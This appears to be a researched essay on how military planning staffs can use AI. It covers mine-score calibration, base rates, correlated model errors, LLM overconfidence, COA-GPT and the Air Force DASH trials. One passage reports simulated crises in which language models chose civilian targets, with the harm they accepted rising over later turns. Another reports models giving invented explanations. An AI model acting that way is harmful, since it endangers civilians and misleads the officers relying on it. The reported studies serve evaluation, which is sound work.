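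Part of the gap probably came from how the problems were selected. The model kept only those it gave at least a 50 per cent chance, and choosing cases by their high estimates tends to pick out cases where the estimate is too high. A staff that looks only at the route with the best score tends to overestimate that route for the same reason.

Whether a model's score is a ranking or a probability can change the convoy's decision. In the earlier expected-utility calculation, a 5 per cent chance of a mine strike gave the northern road 95 points, against 96 for the southern one. If only one in a hundred roads with a score of 0.05 turns out to be mined, the northern road gets 99 points and becomes the better choice.

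To check calibration, a staff needs past scores and the results of later inspections. Suppose engineers have inspected 200 segments that scored about 0.3. If they found mines in about 60, the scores are well calibrated at that level. If they found mines in only 12, the staff can treat a score of 0.3 as about a 6 per cent chance of mines while conditions stay the same.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. In a district where 2 per cent of road segments are mined, a model that scores every segment 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose between roads.

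### From a flag to a probability

Some models return only a flag. To estimate the probability that a flagged segment is mined, the staff needs to know how often the model flags mined segments, how often it flags clear ones, and the *base rate*, which is the share of examined segments that are mined.

Suppose 2 per cent of segments are mined. The model flags 90 per cent of the mined segments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 segments, the results would on average be:

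| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clear | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flagged segments, 18 are mined, or about 27 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(mined | flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

A flag raises the probability that a segment is mined from 2 to 27 per cent, not to 90 per cent, even though the model finds 90 per cent of mines. Clear segments are so much more common than mined ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. An unflagged segment has a probability of 2 in 933, or about 0.2 per cent, of being mined. The commander has to weigh the losses at stake to decide what probability justifies stopping the trucks.

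Now suppose the convoy moves to a district where only 0.2 per cent of segments are mined. Out of 10,000 segments, 20 are mined and the model flags 18 of them, but it also flags 499 clear ones. The probability that a flagged segment is mined is then 18 in 517, or about 3.5 per cent, even though the model is as accurate as before. Someone watching the screen might not notice the difference, because flags per 1,000 segments fall only from 67 to about 52.

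Base rates can differ this much within one country. Dulce Rubio and colleagues report that half of Colombia's recorded mine victims were in nearly 2 per cent of its municipalities, so a national average would be misleading almost everywhere. A staff can estimate a local rate from nearby clearance records and the engineers' knowledge, and should use a range if it is unsure. If between 1 and 4 per cent of segments are mined, a segment that this model flags has a 15 to 43 per cent probability of being mined.

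The model's error rates can change as well. Suppose that on unfamiliar soil it finds only 70 per cent of the mines and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clear segments. If 2 per cent of segments are mined, a flagged segment would have a 12.5 per cent chance of being mined. The chance for an unflagged segment would more than triple, to about 0.7 per cent.

The chance of at least one false flag grows with the length of a route, just as the risk of a mine does. Stadelmann and colleagues describe inspection software that is wrong on 5 per cent of images and sometimes needs 30 images to examine one object. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error across those 30 images is 78.5 per cent. On the same assumptions, a mine-free road of 30 segments would get at least one false flag nearly four times out of five, so a staff that ruled out every flagged road would have few left.

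The Colombian model shows these effects in real data, where only 1.6 per cent of squares were mined. It ranked a mined square above a clear one about 93 per cent of the time, but its average precision was only about 29 per cent. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged squares that are really mined, averaged over different cut-offs. The model did far better than the 1.6 per cent expected from random guessing, but most of its flags would still be false alarms. Results also varied widely between municipalities.

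The wording of a result can make this clearer. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the CSET framework, suggests that a system should report how often unrest followed certain indicators instead of giving a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. For the convoy, the screen could show "18 of the last 67 flagged segments had mines". This wording prompts the staff to ask where those 67 segments were and whether today's road resembles them.

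### Asking a second model

Suppose a second model with the same accuracy checks the 67 segments that the first model flagged. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it will flag on average 90 per cent of the 18 mined segments (16.2) and 5 per cent of the 49 clear ones (2.45). The probability that a segment is mined therefore rises from 27 to about 87 per cent if the second model also flags it, and falls to about 4 per cent if it does not.

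If the second model makes exactly the same errors as the first, it flags the same 67 segments and the probability stays at 27 per cent. Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. For example, if the second model flags 90 per cent of the 18 mined segments but repeats half of the first one's false alarms, a segment flagged by both has about a 40 per cent chance of being mined.

Two image models that use the same camera and similar training data may both mistake a buried pipe for a mine. The recent measurements of shared errors come from language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors among more accurate models, so better models may be less useful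 as checks on each other.

Taking a majority vote among models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not always identify which one.

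These results don't show how often two mine-detection models make the same errors. The staff can measure this on segments engineers have already inspected, by counting how often the second model repeats the first one's errors. Different kinds of evidence, such as an engineer's probe or a report from a villager who drove a cart up the road this morning, are more likely to be independent because they aren't affected by a shadow in a photograph that could mislead both models.

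### Reading a language model's text

A model's summary of forty patrol reports has no single detection rate or score, because it may contain both accurate and invented sentences.

Stadelmann and colleagues explain that language models learn which text is statistically plausible, not which statements are true. They describe a question in which a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", says he can't operate on his son. Asked how the surgeon is related to the boy, a model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. The explanation fits a well-known riddle with slightly different wording, but not this question. A model could make the same kind of mistake with a patrol report that the main road is clear and the usual detour is mined, if there had been dozens of earlier reports of the opposite.

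CSET's framework warns that invented reasons tend to match what the user expects, and cites research in which they made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents. The models got 83 to 89 per cent right when they received only the documents that contained the answer. When they had to search the whole collection, accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model.

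Questions that linked more facts were harder. When the models searched the whole collection, they correctly answered 92 to 100 per cent of the questions with two linked look-ups, but only 38 to 71 per cent of those with five. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only seven questions of the hardest type, and Sánchez found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. But the task is similar to staff work. To tell whether the southern bridge can carry the convoy, a model might have to find the latest engineer report and a later correction to it, then look up the weight of a loaded truck.

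Sánchez also describes a case outside the test in which a model combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows a weakness in spot checks. An officer who finds three figures correct may trust the explanation as well. Sánchez recommends that every claim have a "receipt", a link to the document that supports it. In the convoy's summary, each statement about a bridge would link to the patrol report it came from, and the staff would open the links for the statements that affect the choice of road.

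A model's stated confidence is of limited help in judging whether its answer is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were too confident on hard questions, where a staff would most need a warning, and not confident enough on easy ones. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34 per cent, but their true chance of being right was about 10 per cent.

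Models differ a good deal in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four answers and always stating 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was newer than several models that beat it, so a staff can't assume that an update has improved calibration.

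*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) attributes these errors to the way a model states its confidence, which is by generating text based on how people express confidence rather than on how often the model is right when it does so. The paper adds that even a useful self-assessment gets worse under distribution shift. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal numbers contained a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was right, but that the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to that signal.

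Extra training may fix this weakness. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it changed a model so that most of its remaining errors came with low confidence. A headquarters can ask the vendor whether the model has had such training and whether anyone has tested the result on military reports.

The staff can also ask the same question in two different wordings, neither of which hints at the preferred road. If the answers conflict, someone has to read the original reports. Agreement is only weak support, because the model may have made the same mistake both times.

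### Whether more information helps

All these checks produce more information, and a staff short of time may not be able to use it. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making* (Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella, 1998) reports on 74 sessions in which 29 senior Israeli air force commanders used an air-defence training simulator. The commanders had either complete or incomplete information, and either limited or unlimited time. Complete information usually improved their performance. Under time pressure, however, it helped top commanders but not mid-level field commanders.

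The study is small, and the two groups differed in experience and probably in other ways, so it can't show why field commanders gained nothing. It also compared complete with incomplete information, and did not test model outputs that may be wrong. Still, it is a reason not to send every score and image to a convoy leader at a junction. The staff could decide before departure which two or three facts would change the route and send only those. Probasco and colleagues mention a similar rule of thumb from General Colin Powell. He advised deciding with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information, because waiting for more often makes the decision too late, although nobody can measure such percentages.

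Experiments on whether explanations help people use a model's output well have had mostly disappointing results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 per cent of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation. With the explanation, they became more confident but not more accurate. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76 per cent of the time, so many would probably have done better by accepting its answers more often.

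*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, and no explanation. The type of explanation made no measurable difference to people's confidence or to how much they said they relied on the system. People were slightly more confident when the system was more certain. Stated certainty can therefore affect people's confidence even when an explanation doesn't, which is a problem if the certainty is badly calibrated.

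*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on stated uncertainty. In one, confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence advice, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the system. Cautious wording made people accept less advice overall without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People's acceptance depended more on the accuracy they had seen for themselves than on the system's stated confidence.

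For the convoy, a low-confidence result should therefore go to someone with different information, such as an engineer who can inspect the road, rather than to another officer looking at the same picture. Operators should also see the model's record on roads that engineers later checked, including the mines it missed.

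## Generating and comparing courses of action with AI

Once the convoy's staff know how far to trust a mine score, someone still has to propose routes, timings and escorts, work out how each proposal might go, and repair or drop the weak ones. This work takes up three of the MDMP's seven steps. Software can now do a version of it in under a minute, which is relevant to the old dispute over whether staffs should compare several plans.

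### How a system produces a plan

A typical arrangement combines a language model with a simulation. The staff gives the model the mission, a description of the terrain, a list of available units and any limits, such as "no driving after dark". The model drafts one or more plans in a fixed format that the simulation can read. The simulation runs each plan many times and records results such as hours taken or trucks lost. The staff reads the drafts, uses ordinary language to ask the model for changes, and runs the simulation again.

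Some systems don't use a language model. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes software that searches for better starting arrangements by simulating many of them in parallel. It can also run as an "anytime" algorithm, which gives its best answer so far whenever someone stops it. The paper concludes that such support is feasible during an operation. It leaves open how to group the results clearly and how the decision-maker should interact with the system, which are large gaps because a commander can't read a hundred plans in the middle of an operation.

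The simulation needs as much checking as the drafts. If the simulated bridge on the southern road can carry unlimited weight, every southern plan will pass.

### COA-GPT

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe an early example from the US Army's research laboratory. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 without extra training, and put short extracts from Army doctrine into the request, along with the positions of all units on both sides. Drafts took seconds, and a finished plan took a few minutes, including time for a person's comments.

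The test took place in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A force had to cross a river by any of four bridges and reach an objective on the far side. The game's built-in program controlled the opposing force, which held fixed positions and flew one fixed patrol. The crossing force gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each opposing unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

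Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with older game-playing programs and with a human expert. One of the older programs had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this single scenario. The text-only version of COA-GPT beat all the older programs on average without human comments, and two rounds of comments raised its score further. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below the human expert. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did, and the expert lost the fewest.

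The expert steered the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, which may explain the extra losses. The human comments were the same two instructions every time, so the results show that the model could follow advice, but not that a busy commander would give good advice. Because the game is mostly deterministic, the 50 runs of each version mainly replayed five plans, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 separate plans would be.

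Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the arrangement is still in use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a US project begun in March 2025 to draft operations plans with language models and wargame them automatically. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 a senior Air Force official still described the change as something that would happen in the coming years.

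### What the score leaves out

In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Vincenzo Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, objects that under COA-GPT's scoring, a plan that turns the population against the force can still do well on losses and ground gained. The score leaves out what civilians want, how the people involved see the result, and what happens a year later. It also assumes that the planner knows where everything is and that every action has its intended effect.

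A score used to compare courses of action can leave out important consequences. Suppose a convoy simulation gives ten points for each truck that arrives and subtracts ten for each truck lost. One plan sends twelve trucks up the northern road and loses one to a mine, killing the driver, for a score of 110 − 10 = 100. Another sends ten trucks south, and all of them arrive, which also scores 100. A heavier penalty for lost trucks would break the tie, but the score would still not count the seedlings the trucks crushed, and the farmers who planted them may not warn the next convoy about a mine.

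Gallitelli accepts that staffs need numbers to judge whether a force is large enough for its task. The criticism is also somewhat unfair to COA-GPT, whose score was used to compare programs in a game. Paper methods such as the decision matrix have the same weakness. It becomes serious when plans are filtered by score before people see them.

Knowing that a measure is crude may not help much. Gallitelli cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success in Vietnam, yet the count continued. A staff could at least note beside each plan's score who would suffer harm that the score omits, so that the commander also sees the effects on crops and villagers.

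### The Air Force's trials

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a military software team build tools for one part of battle management, and serving operators work on simulated problems with and without the tools. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* covers the first experiment. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* are the main sources for the second. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is an official account of the third.

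| Trial | Speed | Number of options | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decisions about seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid solutions | Counted only in the number of valid solutions |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | 10 against 3 in one account, 30 times as many in another | Officially on a par with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | No figure published | 97 per cent for the best tool, 48 per cent for people |

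Tools that generate many options can leave people with hours of checking. In the second trial, which involved matching weapons to targets, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The U.S. Department of War mentions one algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time and could have passed 90 per cent after a single adjustment. At 70 per cent, about 90 of every 300 options would be invalid. An officer who spent a minute on each option would need five hours to check all 300, while the human teams took 16 minutes to write their three.

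Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one of his examples, the day was cloudy and the software proposed a sensor that does not work through cloud. An experienced operator would spot that error at once in a short list, but might miss it among hundreds of options.

Officials quote the third trial most, because the software was better than the human planners as well as faster. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, cautioned that the organisers had chosen unfamiliar problems and deliberately put the operators under stress. He added that one participant was an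 enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, and that everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the human operators often forgot or misremembered under pressure.

The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance before the trial began. The 97 per cent figure therefore reflects both the software and the work of the people who prepared its data. A convoy staff would not get the same result by pasting in forty patrol reports, some of them handwritten. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

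Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of operators or identifies who judged the plans. The number of operators matters less than who the judges were. Even if the operators had written only 25 plans and 12 were workable, their true rate would probably lie between about 30 and 66 per cent, far below 97. But a neatly formatted plan can look complete, and a judge who knows that a machine wrote it may be too generous or too harsh. In a convincing trial, experienced planners would mark all the plans in one format without knowing who or what had produced them.

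The third trial also did not properly retest the fault that Claude had described, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather and the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs. That is encouraging, but software can fail to account for weather without inventing anything.

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) describes a May 2026 experiment in which the Air Force joined three kinds of tool into one chain. A captain said that a task that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now took a fifth or a sixth of that time. Some of the gain may have come from the team's extra week of practice. Operators evaluated the tools while developers sat behind them and changed the software, which helps improve a tool but makes its performance hard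 to measure. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends resembled the previous results, although the analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

Errors also accumulate along a chain of tools. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 73 per cent of plans will be free of errors.

The most recent trial, in July 2026, moved to ambiguous problems that require trade-offs. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for it. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but they make it harder to grade whether a plan is "workable". Sensible judges can agree that two plans are feasible and still disagree about which is better.

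### Officers who wargamed their way to a bad plan

The published DASH figures mostly measure the options rather than people's choices among them. An older Army experiment did measure choices. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues (1996) gave a division's planning problem to officers working alone or in pairs. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs could use two aids: a display of information about the opposing force and a wargaming program that projected the result of any plan they entered.

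The opening briefing said that a strong opposing formation would probably go elsewhere. It was actually heading for the officers' sector, and they had to discover this from the reports. Because the formation was so strong, the researchers considered defence the right choice and an attack likely to fail.

| | Chose to defend |
|---|---|
| Pairs who used the aids | 0 of 8 |
| Pairs without aids | 7 of 9 |
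| Individuals who used the aids | 2 of 5 |
| Individuals without aids | 2 of 9 |

The table leaves out one pair and four individuals who declined to use the aids. Six of the eight aided pairs had found the opposing formation and attacked anyway. If the aids had made no difference to the pairs, a result this lopsided would occur only about 2 times in 1,000.

The officers who used the aids considered an average of 4.3 options, against 1.8 for those who did not, and did not take significantly longer. The aided pairs had a better process by Janis and Mann's test of surveying a wide range of alternatives, but they all chose plans that would probably have failed.

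Leddo and colleagues found that many aided pairs ran the wargame without parts of the opposing force, arguing that those units would not take part. The program then projected success, and the pair chose that plan. The researchers suggest that the program may have worsened groupthink. Working in a group alone can't explain this, because the unaided pairs were the most cautious of all. More likely, two officers could talk each other into an assumption and then take the program's result as independent support for it. In the convoy's case, a staff might leave the mines beyond the quarry out of the simulation because nobody has seen any there since October, then count twenty safe simulated trips as evidence that the road is clear.

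The experiment was small, the problem had no official solution, and the account of how the pairs misused the program comes from observation rather than a count. The experiment also tested only a situation in which caution was right. If the opposing formation had gone elsewhere, the eight attacks might have been good decisions. The results therefore support the claim that the aids made pairs bolder more strongly than the claim that the aids would make pairs worse planners in general.

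Testing the same idea only on individuals might not have revealed the danger. In an earlier study in the series, 10 of 15 officers who saw projected results changed their minds at least once across two scenarios, so the projections seemed to keep officers from committing too early. Individuals also did better with the aids in the later experiment, where three of the five who used them found the hidden formation, compared with one of the nine who did not.

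### Would a learned system have the same effect?

The program calculated correctly, but the officers had entered a weaker opponent than the one they faced, so the software's age had little to do with the result. A staff can make the same error with one sentence in its request to a language model, such as "Assume the road is clear beyond the quarry." It will get several northern plans, each with a fluent explanation of why it should work.

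Because simulations are easy to repeat, a staff can also mislead itself by testing many versions of a plan and picking the one with the best results. If it simulates twenty versions ten times each, and every version has a true success rate of 70 per cent, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will succeed in nine or ten of its runs. A staff that picks this version will think it has a success rate of at least 90 per cent. It can correct this estimate by running new simulations of the chosen version, which will succeed about seven times in ten.

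Newer systems could also help by taking mine reports straight from the headquarters' database, so that no officer has to enter them, and by running every plan with and without each disputed assumption. In the Army experiment, no one who had failed to find the opposing formation tested a plan with it present. A program could add that run without being asked. Whether these features help will depend on who can switch them off. If planners can exclude a report with one click, they have the same freedom as the officers who left units out of the wargame.

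### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also let language models make the decisions, to study the preferences in their plans. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for the countries involved over several turns. All three sometimes chose civilian objects as targets, which the law of armed conflict forbids. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. A measure of the civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

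Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are not a reliable guide to a tool bought in late 2026. Drinkall did not claim that the rates predicted how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models also acted without a staff that could reject their proposals. The test design is still useful because a headquarters can repeat the test on the model it has.

Because models differ greatly, replacing the model inside a planning tool can change which harms its draft plans allow. Staff may not notice the replacement. In the Air Force's chained experiment, the screen looked the same whichever company's software was running. This makes the tools easier to use, but it removes an obvious sign that the drafts now come from different software.

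The rise over successive turns is a reason to test long exchanges as well as single answers. A convoy staff could prepare thirty problems in which the quickest route crosses a hospital's grounds. It would count how often the model's first draft takes that route, then ask five times for a faster plan and count again. If the number rises, the staff should restate its limits at each revision and check the last draft against the original limits.

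### Keeping the staff thinking

A lieutenant in the third DASH trial called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Building on a draft is sensible, but planners tend to stay close to the first plan they receive, as Meerveld and colleagues noted. A staff given a machine-generated plan to truck food along a northern route may spend its time improving the spacing of the trucks and never consider sending the food by river.

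As a precaution, people can write down an option before they see the machine's. Three officers could each take five minutes to sketch a plan alone, as participants in a premortem write alone before they speak. People also tend to settle early on their own ideas, as Fallesen and colleagues found, but three separate sketches reduce the risk that one early idea takes over. The DASH trials compared people with and without software, but their published results don't show whether it matters who drafts first. The case for this precaution therefore rests on research on anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgements.

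In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach called evaluative AI. People name the options they are considering, and the system gives evidence for and against each without recommending one. For the southern road, it might list two dry days and a recent safe trip as evidence for, and an uninspected bridge as evidence against. In later civilian experiments, Miller and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions with a version of this system than with one that gave recommendations. They also relied on it less, though they were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

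The Army's wargaming program shows a risk of this approach, since it also made no recommendations. The officers chose what to ask it, and they asked about the cases they hoped for. An evaluative system therefore has to present evidence that its users did not request. Leddo and colleagues suggested a procedure in which the software prompts planners for their reasons, identifies the assumptions, and has them describe how each could prove false. They did not test it in these studies, but they cite work from 1989 in which training about biases, together with displays that highlighted uncertainty, made people less likely to draw strong conclusions from limited or conflicting information.

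A language model can produce an objection to anything, and if every route comes with five objections, the staff learns to skip them. It would be more useful to ask the model for the one report that counts most heavily against each route, with a link to it, and for something the staff could check before departure that would rule the route out.

Another precaution is to require options that differ in kind. COA-GPT's instructions already asked for courses of action that "differ significantly from the others", but the test did not score whether they did. A practical definition is that two options differ in kind if the fact most likely to ruin one would leave the other workable. Ten southern plans with different departure times all depend on the bridge, so if there is a 10 per cent chance that it can't carry the trucks, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten fail. If the staff adds a river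 plan with a 70 per cent chance of working, independent of the bridge, the chance that every option fails drops to 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent.

None of the trials described here tested this rule, but a staff can apply it by hand in a few minutes. They write under each plan the one fact that would make it fail, then cross out any plan that repeats a fact already written. Software could do the first sorting, but the staff would have to check it, because a model without information about the bridge will list the ten southern plans as ten different options.

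### Whether cheap options are worth comparing

Schmitt and Klein's objection that several plans take too long to develop is now weaker. If a model can draft a second and third plan in a minute, a staff saves almost no drafting time by considering only one. Fast drafting also removes an excuse for the throwaway options that Brender described, although a model can write such an option so well that nobody recognises it as a throwaway.

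Generating more plans doesn't help a staff that has misunderstood the problem. For example, if the staff asks a model for ways to move forty tonnes by road when the town needs insulin and baby food, all 300 drafts will use too many trucks. Defining the problem carefully matters more than it did before, because a mistake in the definition now spreads to every option within seconds.

When software can generate plans easily, the main limit is the time staff have to check them. Suppose the convoy's staff has an hour and needs twelve minutes to test each plan properly by calling the engineers, reading the latest bridge report and discussing what could go wrong. It can test only five plans, even if the software produces 5,000. Being able to generate plans easily therefore strengthens the case for comparing a few that would fail for different reasons, but adds very little to the case for comparing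 hundreds. It also makes the final choice depend more on the method used to cut the hundreds to five.

The Air Force is moving towards having software generate courses of action. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes people who help to create the options from people who make final decisions after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. People in the second group can compare the options carefully and still miss a good one if the ranking dropped it. A staff can guard against this by looking at the best plan of each kind instead of the five highest-scoring plans, and by always including one that a person wrote.

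Drafting by hand also taught officers the details of a plan and the reasons for them, a benefit that speed figures don't measure. An officer who receives a southern plan in eight seconds, rather than spending two hours working it out, may not know why the trucks leave at five or where they can turn round, and will discover this when the convoy leader calls from a blocked road. The staff could use some of the time saved to have that officer explain the plan aloud, without the screen, to the people who will drive the route.

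## Setting values and thresholds, and choosing

A road segment that the mine-detection model flags has a 27 per cent chance of holding a mine in one district and a 3.5 per cent chance in another. To act on either figure, the staff has to decide how bad a mine strike would be compared with the measures needed to avoid it.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a detour always avoids the mine but causes a loss of 10 units, while hitting a mine causes a loss of 100. For simplicity, assume that a convoy entering a mined segment always hits the mine. The losses can be measured in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

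At 27 per cent, driving on has an expected loss of 0.27 × 100 = 27. The detour costs only 10, so the convoy should detour. At 3.5 per cent, driving on has an expected loss of 3.5, so the convoy should drive on. The two options are equally good when the probability is

cost of the detour / loss from a strike = 10 / 100 = 0.10

The *decision threshold* is the probability above which acting on a warning has the lower expected loss. Weather forecasters call it the cost-loss ratio, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, traces the rule to work published in 1952 and 1977. The ratio differs between users. If an ambulance with a dying patient reached the flagged segment, the detour might carry a loss of 50 units, and the ambulance should then drive on at a probability of 27 per cent.

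Doctors use an equivalent formula to decide when to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the convoy, B is 100 − 10 = 90 and H is 10, which again gives 0.10.

They also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. Suppose half the mines on the road fail to explode under a truck. The staff can halve either the probability or the loss. Either way, driving on has an expected loss of about 13.5 in the first district, so the convoy should still detour. A staff that halves both gets less than 7 and wrongly drives on.

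*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) points out that the rule works only if the probability is calibrated. The probability must also cover the whole route. If segments are independent, a road of 60 unflagged segments in the first district has about a 12 per cent chance of containing at least one mine, which is above the threshold.

### What a survey is worth

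The convoy may have a third choice, which is to wait while engineers survey the segment. As in the earlier choice between two roads, the *value of information* is the expected loss that it saves. For a perfect survey, it is

the smaller of C and p × L, minus p × C

where p is the probability of a mine, C the cost of the detour and L the loss from a strike. The first part is the expected loss of the best choice without a survey. The second part is the expected loss with one, because the convoy then detours only if there is a mine.

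At a probability of 27 per cent, a perfect survey reduces the expected loss from 10 to 2.7, so it is worth about 7.3 units. At 3.5 per cent, it reduces the loss from 3.5 to 0.35, so it is worth about 3.1. These values are upper limits for any real survey.

Waiting also causes losses, which *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, a paper on testing chemicals, counts against the value of a test. If the survey takes half a day and the delay causes a loss of 4 units, the convoy should wait when the probability is 27 per cent and drive on at once when it is 3.5 per cent. With these numbers, waiting is best whenever the probability is between about 4.4 and 60 per cent. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the same three-way choice in medicine, where doctors can rule a disease out, test for it, or treat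 it without testing, depending on how likely it is.

A second detection model is quicker than a survey but makes mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it would on average flag 18.65 of the first district's 67 flagged segments and pass 48.35, of which 1.8 would be mined. If the convoy detours around the segments that both models flagged and drives over the rest, its average loss per flagged segment is (18.65 × 10 + 1.8 × 100) / 67, or about 5.5. The second model is therefore worth about 4.5 units per segment.

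### If a strike costs 1,000

The loss of 100 was an assumption. If the staff sets it at 1,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

| Loss from a strike | Chance of a mine | Choice without more information | Value of a perfect survey | Value of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | Detour | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 3.5% | Drive on | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 27% | Detour | 7.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | Detour | 9.7 | 5.7 |

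In the second district, the higher loss changes the choice and triples the value of a survey. The value of a survey stays the same in the first district because the convoy was going to detour there anyway. A survey can only prevent an unnecessary detour, and the loss from that is still 10.

The second model no longer has any value in the first district. Even when it passes a segment, the chance of a mine is still about 3.7 per cent, so the convoy detours whatever the model returns. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* states that information has value only if it can change the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that such figures assume people use the information as well as possible. A staff that misreads or ignores the second model will gain less than the table shows.

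Very high losses also make a model's task harder, because it has to distinguish between very small probabilities. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), the forecasts of rain and wind speed had little value for users with a cost-loss ratio below 1 per cent. The same may be true for a commander who thinks a strike is more than a hundred times as bad as a detour, and who may benefit more from engineers than from a better model.

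### Where the numbers come from

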